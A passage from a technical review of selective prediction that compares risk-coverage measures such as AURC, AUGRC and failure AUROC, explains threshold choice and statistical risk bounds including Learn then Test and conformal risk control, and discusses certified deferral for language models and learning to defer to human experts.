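### The area under the generalized curve

Traub and colleagues object to averaging selective risk over thresholds, because selective risk describes only the accepted cases, which change with the threshold. They instead average the generalized risk, the share of all cases that are silent failures. At coverage $c$, it equals $c$ times the selective risk. It therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.20 for Model A, while for Model B it stays at 0 until 80% coverage and then rises to 0.20.

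The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the share of silent failures averaged over all coverages. It is 0.100 for Model A and 0.020 for Model B, and it can never exceed 0.5. Traub and colleagues proved that it depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot\mathrm{acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$$

To see where the terms come from, draw two cases at random and use the confidence of one as the threshold for the other. AUGRC is the probability that the case under test is wrong and still gets accepted. There are two ways for this to happen:

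- The threshold case is right and the tested case is wrong, which has probability $\mathrm{acc}\cdot(1-\mathrm{acc})$, and the wrong one has the higher confidence, which has probability $1-\mathrm{AUROC}$. A better ranking reduces this term.
- Both cases are wrong, which has probability $(1-\mathrm{acc})^2$. The tested case then has the higher confidence half the time. No ranking can reduce this term, because at full coverage the system accepts every error.

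For Model A the terms are 0.08 and 0.02, and for Model B they are 0 and 0.02. (Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that two random cases are both wrong, or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence. That probability is twice the AUGRC.)

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.200 | 0.0215 |
| Excess AURC | 0.179 | 0 |
| Normalized AURC | 1 | 0 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
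| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.020 |

When two confidence scores come from the same classifier, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as failure AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compared two such scores and confirmed the formula relating AUGRC to AUROC on its own data to within 0.00001. It reports AUROC and makes no separate claim from AUGRC, because agreement between the two would not be independent evidence.

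### Failure AUROC ignores accuracy

Failure AUROC alone is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers because it ignores how many errors each one makes. For example, one classifier might be right on 99% of cases with an AUROC of 0.70, and another right on 60% with an AUROC of 0.90. An evaluator using only AUROC would choose the second because it separates its errors from its correct answers better, even though it makes 40 times as many errors. The second classifier's AUGRC is 0.104, against 0.003 for the first, so on average it produces over 30 times as many silent failures.

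The same problem can arise when an evaluator thinks they are comparing only confidence scores. Some scores come from running a network several times and averaging the outputs, which also changes the predictions. Others need a different training method. In both cases the model makes different errors, and AUROC does not reflect how many there are.

This insensitivity helps show why a system has got worse. If the error rate rises while failure AUROC stays the same, the classifier has deteriorated but the scores still separate right from wrong answers as well as before.

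### How much each error counts

AURC and AUGRC are both weighted sums of errors. In AURC, the error at rank $r$, counted from the most confident case, adds $1/t$ to the selective risk at every step $t$ from $r$ to $N$. Its total contribution is

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=r}^{N}\frac1t$$

In AUGRC, each of those steps adds the same amount, $1/N$, so the contribution is $(N-r+1)/N^2$. For 1,000 cases, the contributions are as follows.

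| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

An error at the top of the ranking counts about eleven times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC. Moving one of Model B's 200 errors to first place would raise the model's AURC by a third, from 0.0215 to 0.029, and its AUGRC from 0.020 to 0.021.

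Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weight AURC gives each case when data is unlimited. A case with higher confidence than a share $q$ of all cases has the weight $-\ln(1-q)$, which is 0.7 at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th. The weights average 1, so AURC is an error rate that counts confident errors more. The most confident tenth of cases has 33% of the total weight in AURC, compared with 19% in AUGRC, where weights grow in proportion to $q$.

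Because of this difference, the two areas can rank systems in opposite orders. The two calibrated models from the comparison of Brier score and log loss, here called C and D, can serve as an example. Both are right on 80% of cases. Model C gives half its cases a confidence of 1.00 and the other half 0.60, while Model D gives 70% of its cases 0.95 and the rest 0.45. We assume that the scores within each group differ slightly, in a way unrelated to correctness, so that each model can reach any coverage.

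| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 0% | 5% |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 11.4% | 5% |
| AURC | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.0475 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.813 | 0.828 |

Model C makes no errors in the most confident half of its predictions, which gives it the lower AURC. Model D has the better AUGRC and failure AUROC because more of its errors are near the bottom of the confidence ranking. The curves cross at 57% coverage, so Model C has lower risk below that point and Model D has lower risk above it.

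### Traub and colleagues' case against AURC

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should respond to both accuracy and ranking quality.
- It should improve whenever one of the two improves and the other stays the same.
- Its assessment of the ranking should have a simple interpretation, as AUROC's does.
- It should work with any confidence score, including those that are not probabilities.
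- It should allow other definitions of error, for tasks where plain accuracy is unsuitable.

By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. AURC fails the second because Model D has a worse AURC than Model C despite equal accuracy and a higher AUROC. It also fails the third. Failure AUROC does not reflect accuracy, and the Brier score and log loss also measure calibration, which doesn't affect what a system accepts at a given coverage.

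They then tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on the six image datasets of FD-Shifts, an existing benchmark. They repeated the rankings on 500 bootstrap samples of each test set. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Each ranking was stable across the bootstrap samples, so chance in the test data does not explain the difference. The rankings also differed when both used the same training settings. None of the other 12 scores beat the ordinary one, the largest softmax probability, in every experiment.

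One comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how a few images can decide the result. The DeepGamblers method trains a network to produce its own score for abstaining. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but by AURC it came eighth among all 13 scores, while dropout came fifth. By AUGRC, DeepGamblers came third and dropout seventh.

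The cause was a few confident errors. Four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were in the most confident 27% of the images, and each produced a visible spike in its selective risk. Traub and colleagues found that these images were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC can therefore magnify faults in the labels, much as log loss does.

### The case for AURC

A safety evaluator may want confident errors to count for more. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) chose excess AURC over AUGRC for this reason when they tested Android malware classifiers in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. When the operator raises the threshold, the system defers low-confidence errors first, so analysts don't see the confident ones unless the system defers almost everything.

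Their data contained more than a few such errors. The mistakes of a detector called CADE were concentrated among apps that looked typical, where its confidence was high, even though it is designed to flag apps far from the known groups as the likely mistakes. A measure that gives little extra weight to the top of the ranking would understate this fault. Some of these mistakes may be labelling errors, because the labels come from antivirus programs, whose verdicts can change. The choice of measure made less difference here than on the image datasets, since the rankings by excess AURC and AUGRC had a correlation of 0.91.

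The argument is weaker for a system whose coverage is already known. At 80% coverage, the system accepts the errors at both rank 1 and rank 500, and each is one silent failure. AURC gives the error at rank 1 more weight only because it includes coverages below 50%, where the system would defer more than half of its cases. AURC suits an operator who might have to raise the threshold that far, for instance after an incident, and needs to know whether that would help. For comparing methods in general, AUGRC is the better default, because its value has a direct meaning and depends less on a few labels. An evaluator who reports AURC should inspect the most confident errors by hand, as with log loss.

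### Errors that differ in cost

A risk-coverage curve that counts only right and wrong answers treats every error as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (2026) proved that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC and excess AURC, however much those errors differ in harm. For example, one classifier's error at rank 50 might be a missed cancer, and another's a false alarm that a second scan would clear up. The proof covers any measure computed only from the order of right and wrong answers, so it also applies to AUGRC in its usual form and to failure AUROC. *UtilityBench* also shows that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from a measure that accounts for harm.

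One remedy is to replace the 0 or 1 for each case with a penalty, such as 10 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm. The formulas for AURC and AUGRC still work, but failure AUROC needs a yes-or-no definition of error. Another option is to change the vertical axis. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) plots the share of accepted dangerous cases that the classifier missed, so that many easy, harmless cases can't hide the misses.

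### Estimating the area from a finite test set

The left end of the curve is the least reliable because it depends on very few cases. The first point covers only one case, so its selective risk is either 0% or 100%. If a model's true error rate is 20% at every confidence level, the selective risk has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points among the 10 most confident cases and 1.4 points among the 800 most confident. A spike at low coverage may therefore come from a single error, and a curve may start at 0% by chance.

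AURC gives these unstable points as much weight as any others. Zhou and colleagues calculated how far each case's weight in a sample is likely to be from its weight in the population. With 1,000 cases, the median case has a weight of 0.69 with a typical error of 0.03, but the most confident case has a weight of 7.5 with a typical error of 1.3. The estimated AURC still converges on the true value, though slightly more slowly than an ordinary average.

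They analysed two estimators. One is the usual AURC, rewritten as a weighted sum so that it needs only one sorting step. The other replaces the sum of $1/t$ in each weight with $\ln\frac{N+1}{r}$, which always gives a slightly lower result. They tested both on samples of 8 to 1,024 cases from image and text datasets, and both came closer to the AURC of the whole test set as the samples grew.

A third formula, a simpler score called SELE, was far below the reference, and doubling it usually gave a value that was too high. Franc and colleagues had proposed SELE as an approximation to AURC that is easier to use in training. Its formula is the same as the one for AUGRC, so this result is not evidence against AUGRC as a measure, but it does mean that an evaluator cannot convert one area into the other. Franc and colleagues had also claimed that twice the SELE score is never below AURC, but Zhou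 and colleagues found a counterexample. When only the most confident of five cases is wrong, AURC is 0.46 and twice the SELE score is 0.40.

Small differences in the calculation also affect published values. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines, starts at a coverage of $1/n$ instead of 0, and divides by the width of that range. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 evenly spaced coverages. For Model B, the area under the smooth curve is 0.0215 and the average over 1,000 steps is 0.0216. The difference is larger for small test sets, so AURCs from different papers may not be comparable to the last digit.

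### Intervals and what they miss

An evaluator can use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the area. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses 200 resampled test sets for its 95% intervals. The bootstrap works better for the area than for ECE, because the area is close to a weighted average of errors and resampling does not bias it upwards. To compare two systems on the same cases, the evaluator should compute both areas on each resampled set and build the interval from their difference. Cases that are hard for both systems then affect the comparison less.

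The bootstrap can't produce a kind of error that the test set doesn't contain. For Model B, it gives an AURC interval of about 0.016 to 0.027. None of the model's 200 errors is near the top of the ranking, so none will be near the top of any resampled set. But a single confident error in the next 1,000 cases could raise AURC to 0.029, above the interval.

In a very small test set, one case can decide a comparison of AURC. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide which medical images an ensemble of classifiers should reject. They report that it reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% over twelve datasets. On a set of head CT scans, its AURC was 0.0089, against 0.2174 for one of the alternatives, which they describe as a 24-fold improvement. All the rejection rates for that set are multiples of 1/30, and the accuracies fit the same pattern, so the test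 set probably had only 30 images. In a set that size, misclassifying the image that would be rejected last adds 0.133 to AURC, about fifteen times the new method's AURC.

Their results table lists six of the datasets, without intervals. For ensembles of five networks, the head CT scans account for more than half of the table's total AURC, with both the standard ensemble and the new method. An average over these datasets therefore depends mainly on about 30 images. The new method may well be better, since it also had the lowest or joint lowest AURC on the other five datasets, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

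### Pooling several test sets

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests a separately trained model on each. The evaluator can then average the folds' AURCs or pool all the cases into one ranking. The Pap smear study reports the average because its models had different temperatures and their scores were not on the same scale.

The average and pooled AURC can differ widely. Suppose Model B is used at two hospitals, and all its scores are 0.10 lower at the second. It ranks its cases perfectly at each hospital, so the average AURC is 0.0215. In the pooled ranking, the first hospital's errors, at 0.91, rank above the second hospital's correct answers, at 0.89, and AURC is 0.085. The average is the relevant figure if each hospital sets its own threshold, and the pooled value is relevant if both must use the same one. Similarly, Herzog and colleagues rank apps separately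 within each month because their system gets a new threshold every month.

### Crossing curves and partial areas

The area under the curve is a single number, so it cannot show that one system is better at low coverage and another at high coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* found in one experiment that a policy can do best at coverages of 50 to 70%, and so have a favourable area, but still do worse at the 80% the evaluators had chosen. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports a similar conflict in an experiment on matching phrases to database entries. One confidence score had the better area by 0.102 to 0.113, but the other was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point. Neither gap was large enough to rule out chance.

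If the likely range of coverage is known, the evaluator can average the risk over that range alone. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this purpose. For example, if staff can review 10% to 30% of cases, coverage will be between 70% and 90%. In that range, Model D has a lower mean selective risk than Model C (11.0% versus 14.9%), although Model C has the better AURC overall. Model D also has a lower mean generalized risk in that range (9% versus 12%).

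The choice between AURC and AUGRC matters little over a narrow range of coverage. At any one coverage, generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by that coverage, so both rank the systems in the same order. The partial area also leaves out the unstable left end of the curve. However, the evaluator has to fix the range before seeing the results, because when two systems' curves cross, the choice of range can make either one look better.

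When the coverage range is uncertain, the full curve with an interval around it is more informative than any area under it. *ShiftGuard* also reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so readers with different staffing can compare systems at the coverage nearest their own.

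## Choosing a deferral threshold and bounding the error rate

A risk-coverage curve shows every possible threshold, but a system in use needs one. Chow's rule derives it from costs. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a deferral costs $d$, which has to cover the reviewer's time and the reviewer's own errors. If a prediction is right with probability $p$, acting on it has an expected cost of $1-p$, and deferring costs $d$. The system should therefore act when

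$$p \ge 1-d$$

The threshold depends only on $d$, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs €1,000 and a review costs €150, $d$ is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.85.

Often nobody can quantify the harm of an error, so the operator sets a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage instead. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy is still to apply a threshold to the chance of error, choosing at random among cases exactly at the threshold if necessary. For example, Model B gives a confidence of 0.99 to its 800 right answers and 0.91 to its 200 wrong ones. With a maximum selective risk of 1%, it should act on every case at 0.99 and a random 4% of those at 0.91, which adds 8 errors to the 800 right answers.

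### Stated probabilities and fitted thresholds

With $d=0.15$, an operator who treats the scores as probabilities of being correct sets the threshold at 0.85. Another operator might try several thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total loss.

| Threshold | Cost per case, Model A | Cost per case, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, from Chow's rule | 0.15 (defers everything) | 0.20 (acts on everything) |
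| Cheapest on labelled cases | 0.15 (defers everything) | 0.03 (defers the 200 errors) |

Model A scores every case at 0.80, so the literal threshold of 0.85 defers them all, which is right because a 20% chance of error has a higher expected cost than a review. Model B's scores are all above 0.85, so it acts on every case, including its 200 errors. Raising the threshold to 0.95 defers only those errors and reduces the cost per case to $0.2\times0.15=0.03$. No threshold reduces Model A's cost below 0.15. The outcome therefore depends on calibration when the operator applies the literal threshold to the stated probabilities, and on ranking when the operator fits the threshold to labelled cases.

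The operator could also use the labelled cases to recalibrate Model B and then apply the 0.85 threshold, which again gives a cost of 0.03. Recalibration is more convenient if costs change. For example, if reviews become cheaper and $d$ falls to 0.05, the threshold for a calibrated score rises to 0.95 without new labels, whereas a fitted threshold needs a new search.

With a calibrated model and a threshold of 0.85, Chow's rule limits the risk of the least certain accepted case to 15%. The other accepted cases are safer, so the selective risk is lower. If the accepted scores are evenly spread between 0.85 and 1, their mean is 0.925 and the selective risk is 7.5%.

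### Calibration among the accepted cases

This calculation requires selective calibration, meaning that confidence matches accuracy among the cases the system accepts. A low overall ECE does not guarantee it. Suppose a system gives 900 cases a confidence of 0.60 and gets 60% of them right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.95 and gets 75% of them right. The overall ECE is only 0.02. But if the system acts only on cases with confidence above 0.90, it accepts just the second group, and its selective risk is 25% instead of the expected 5%.

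A classifier that is perfectly calibrated at every score can become miscalibrated if the system selects cases on something other than the score. The hospital classifier that was right for 90% of adults and 70% of children at a score of 0.8 is calibrated when both groups are the same size. If a separate filter sends most of the adults' scans to a specialist, the classifier will be right on less than 80% of the remaining cases at that score. The evaluator should therefore measure calibration on the cases that remain after all the filters.

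### An upper bound on selective risk

The threshold with the lowest measured error rate on a sample usually has a higher error rate on new cases, because its low measured rate is partly due to luck. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one labelled sample and count its errors on a second. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) presents this design for a system that uses the proof assistant Lean to check mathematical answers.

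If the system accepts $n$ cases in the second sample and $k$ of them are wrong, the upper bound on its selective risk is the value $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true risk is $b$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound holds with 95% confidence, meaning that at most 5% of such samples would give a bound below the true risk. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

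With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$. To claim a risk below 1%, the evaluator needs $0.99^n\le0.05$, so $n$ must be at least 299. At 60% coverage, that takes about 500 labelled cases. Each error raises the required number of cases, as the table shows for the same claim.

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed | Labelled cases at 60% coverage | Chance of passing if the true risk is 0.5% |
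|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 500 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | about 790 | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | about 1,290 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | about 2,820 | 77% |

With 299 accepted cases, the bare minimum, a system with half the permitted risk would still fail the test more than three times out of four, as the last column shows. The evaluator also has to fix the sample size in advance. Extending the sample to 473 after finding one error in the first 299 cases gives the system a second chance to pass. If the true risk is exactly 1%, this raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to 7.6%.

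The exact binomial bound matters most when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, would require almost 15,000 accepted cases without an error to support the same claim. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the binomial bound is the tightest possible in this setting.

Both bounds assume that the test cases are independent draws from the population the system will serve. Three scans of each of 100 patients therefore provide less evidence than one scan of each of 300 patients.

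### Trying many thresholds on one sample

An evaluator with few labels may want to use all of them both to choose the threshold and to bound the risk. Each unsafe threshold tested then adds a chance that one passes by mistake. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had a 5% chance of passing and the tests were independent, at least one would pass with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Thresholds tested on the same sample share many accepted cases, so the real probability is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

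The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.0025 instead of 0.05, and the minimum number of accepted cases rises from 299 to 597. The minimum grows slowly after that, reaching 986 for 1,000 thresholds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search, in a method they call selection with guaranteed risk:

1. Sort the $m$ labelled cases by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
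2. Compute the exact bound for the accepted cases, using $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ times, and report the last threshold with its bound.

For 5,000 cases this takes 13 tests. Because the labels determine which thresholds the search visits, correcting for 13 tests may not be enough. It is enough if the true selective risk never rises as the threshold goes up. If the scores might rank cases badly, the evaluator should correct for every threshold the search could have visited.

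Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers, using a bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. On CIFAR-10, they set a target error rate of 1% and used about 5,000 images to find the threshold. On another 5,000, the system had an error rate of 0.92% at 79% coverage. On the harder CIFAR-100, a 2% target left only 21% coverage. In all their experiments, the error rate on the held-out images stayed below the bound.

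### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the target $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. If the p-value is small, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold.

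The Bonferroni correction works here too, but testing the thresholds in a fixed order needs no correction. The evaluator starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

The evaluator must fix the order before looking at the labels. The starting point also matters, because with a 1% target, a threshold that accepts fewer than 299 cases cannot pass even without errors, and a sequence that began there would stop immediately. The evaluator can count the cases each threshold accepts from the scores alone, and so can skip such thresholds without using the labels. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

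Learn then Test makes no assumption about the model or the quality of its scores. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but there may be no threshold to certify. It also works for risks other than the error rate, and for several risks at once.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a guarantee that needs fewer cases but promises less. It applies to losses that never increase when the system becomes more cautious. Generalized risk, the share of all cases that are silent failures, has this property, because a higher threshold can turn a silent failure into a deferral but cannot create a new one. Given $n$ labelled cases, the evaluator picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

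$$\frac{(\text{silent failures at } t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The added 1 counts the next case as a silent failure, which is the worst possible outcome. If the labelled cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the probability that the next case becomes a silent failure is at most $\alpha$.

For a 1% target, 99 labelled cases are enough if none is a silent failure. This number is low because the probability averages over the labelled sample as well as the next case, so samples that produce too low a threshold are offset by others. With 99 cases and untied scores, a model with an overall error rate above 1% would have a true generalized risk above 1% in 37% of samples. With 500 cases, where the formula permits four silent failures, this happens in 44% of samples. A hospital that calibrates its system once has only one sample, so it should prefer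 a guarantee that holds in 95% of samples.

Selective risk does not have the required property, because raising the threshold can remove mostly right answers and leave a higher error rate among the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that for such losses the procedure can produce an expected loss close to the maximum. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) extended the guarantee to selective risk by adding a margin. The margin depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is removed from the sample, so it is small if the scores rank cases well. In his test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated margin was 0.006. Adding it raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test deferred more images. He estimated the margin with a bootstrap, for which he gives no proof.

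### Why the guarantee doesn't cover each subgroup

All these methods bound an average over the whole population. Suppose 95% of accepted scans belong to adults, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 5% to children, with an error rate of 8%. The selective risk is 0.59%, so a certified limit of 1% would be correct, and collecting more data would not change that, even though the error rate for children is eight times the limit.

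An error-rate guarantee covers a group only if the evaluator tests that group separately. Learn then Test can do this with one threshold for all groups. It certifies the threshold only if every group passes, so it needs no correction for the number of groups. With ten hospitals and a 1% error limit, each hospital needs at least 299 accepted cases, which takes about 5,000 labelled cases in total at 60% coverage. If each hospital has its own threshold and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that all ten guarantees hold together, the minimum rises to 528 accepted cases per hospital.

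### Certified deferral by language models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied the exact bound to eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. For each model and task, Shen used 200 questions to recalibrate the scores and choose a threshold, with a Bonferroni correction for all the distinct scores.

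With a risk limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task received a certificate.

| Model and task | Coverage on test questions | Selective risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination passed with an error limit of 10%, partly because the samples were small. Each combination had about 20 distinct scores, and so about 20 possible thresholds. With 20 thresholds, a system that accepts all 200 questions can make at most 8 errors and still pass. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.2% of the ARC test questions, so it would typically make about 16 errors on 200 questions. It would need roughly 2,200 labelled questions for an even chance of passing at full coverage.

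Luck also affected the results at the 20% limit. Gemma3-12B received no certificate for ARC, although it had higher accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B (89.2% against 87.9%). The limit allows about 24 errors in 200 questions, and both models would make 22 to 24 on average, so a missing certificate does not mean that a model is unsafe.

Shen's recalibration kept the scores in the same order, so it could not improve failure AUROC, which was between 0.47 and 0.66. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had an ECE of 0.022 on ARC after recalibration, but it answered 34% of the questions correctly and its scores barely separated right from wrong answers, so no threshold passed.

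A certificate also inherits any flaw in the test. The correct answer was always the first option in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, so before Shen shuffled the options, a program that always chose the first one would have qualified for full coverage.

Fine-tuning a model to improve its stated confidence can increase the coverage that can be certified. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluated one such fine-tuning step using Learn then Test and found an increase at every risk limit tested.

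Some targets are out of reach without heavy deferral, however good the scores. If the overall error rate $\mu$ is above the target $\alpha$, even a system that defers nothing but errors has to defer at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of all cases. For Model B and a 1% target, this is 19.2%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing this minimum before any certification. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the models averaged an error rate of 80%, so a 10% target would require deferring at least 78% of the questions. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. At strict targets, between 51 and 80 of them received a certificate, depending on the statistical bound.

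A certificate is valid only for cases like those in the labelled sample. When Shen reused thresholds from ARC on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. In 16 experiments, Kotte moved thresholds to datasets with error rates above the target, and the system missed the target in 14. An operator therefore needs labelled cases from a new task before relying on the old threshold for it.

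## Measuring what happens when cases go to a person

The risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC and certified limits on selective risk all leave out the errors people make on deferred cases. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist still has to read a deferred scan and may misread it.

### System error

System error is the share of all cases that end with a wrong answer, whoever gave it. If $c$ is the coverage, $r$ the selective risk and $e_{\text{person}}$ the person's error rate on the deferred cases, then

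$$\text{system error}=c\,r+(1-c)\,e_{\text{person}}$$

Suppose a classifier acts on 80% of scans with a selective risk of 2%, and the radiologist misreads 15% of the scans it defers. The system error is

$$0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.15=0.046$$

Silent failures account for 1.6 of these 4.6 percentage points. The other 3 points, almost two-thirds of the errors, don't appear on a risk-coverage curve.

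An evaluator who lacks data on the deferred scans might use the radiologist's average error rate instead. If that is 5%, the formula gives a system error rate of 2.6%, which is too low because scans that are hard for the classifier are often hard for the radiologist too. A radiologist who averages 5% but misreads 15% of the deferred fifth misreads only 2.5% of the rest. If she read every scan, her error rate would be 5%, so the system's 4.6% is barely an improvement.

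Deferral beats the model alone only if the person makes fewer errors on the deferred cases than the model would have. It reduces the overall error rate by $(1-c)(e_{\text{model}}-e_{\text{person}})$, where $c$ is the fraction of cases the model keeps and both error rates are measured on the deferred cases. Suppose 20% of cases are deferred and the person misreads 15% of them. Deferral then lowers the overall error rate by 2 percentage points if the model would have misread 25% of the deferred cases, but raises it by 0.6 points if the model would have misread only 12%.

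### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same cost for every deferral. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, charges for the person's actual mistakes instead. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the loss for one case, which in its usual form is

$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{act}\}+\big(\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\ne y\}+\delta\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{defer}\}$$

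Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $h(x)$ is the person's answer, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\delta$ is the penalty for asking the person, on a scale where an error has a penalty of 1.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model is right on a case, $q$ the probability that the person is right, and $\delta$ the added loss from asking the person. The expected loss is $1-p$ if the system acts and $1-q+\delta$ if it defers, so it should defer when $q-\delta>p$. If $\delta=0$, it should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that with several experts, each with a penalty for being consulted, the best choice is the one with the lowest sum of expected loss and penalty.

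A calibrated model supplies only $p$, and $q$ can differ from case to case. Suppose a radiologist is right for 85% of both adults and children, while the hospital classifier, at a score of 0.8, is right for 90% of adults and 70% of children. A rule that uses only the score defers everyone, because the radiologist's 85% is higher than the classifier's average of 80%, and the resulting accuracy is 85%. A rule that also uses the patient's age group defers only the children and reaches 87.5% with half the referrals.

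In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the rejector, the component that determines who answers, must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases that each party handles better.

They also explain why this can be impossible. A person who sees only the model's input cannot beat an ideal model, because the person's chance of being right is a weighted average of the class probabilities, and the ideal model always picks the most probable class. A person can therefore do better than the real model only where it falls short of the ideal, or by knowing something it doesn't. A doctor who has treated a patient for years has such knowledge, but the rejector can't see it either, so it can't tell exactly when the doctor's answer will be better, however much data it learns from.

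### What a deferral rule needs to learn

To estimate $q$, developers need the person's answers on many cases with known outcomes. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) compared several trained rules that needed 8,000 labels per expert for images of skin lesions and 50,000 for small photographs. Such rules may also need retraining when staff change. The paper's alternative needs no training and used 840 labels per expert for the skin images and 1,500 for the photographs. It builds a set of plausible labels for each image, accepts the model's answer if the set contains only one, and otherwise picks the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. It beat the trained rules on the skin images with two of the three models tested, although the experts for those images were simulated.

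Standard training also requires an answer from every expert on every training case. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) queries at most one expert per case. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

A deferral rule that keeps learning in use receives feedback only on the cases it defers. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), one rule estimated the model's accuracy for each group of cases by a plain average. If the model looked accurate on a group early by luck, the rule stopped deferring that group and never received the feedback that would have corrected the estimate. On one set of mathematics problems, this rule's total excess loss ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs. A more cautious rule avoided this problem by deferring a group until even a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy was high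 enough.

### Comparing the system with simpler alternatives

When a system defers cases to a person, the equivalent of a risk-coverage curve plots the system's accuracy against its deferral rate. The curve runs from the model's accuracy when no cases are deferred to the person's accuracy when all of them are. Random deferral follows the straight line between these points, so the curve's height above that line measures how well the deferral rule chooses cases.

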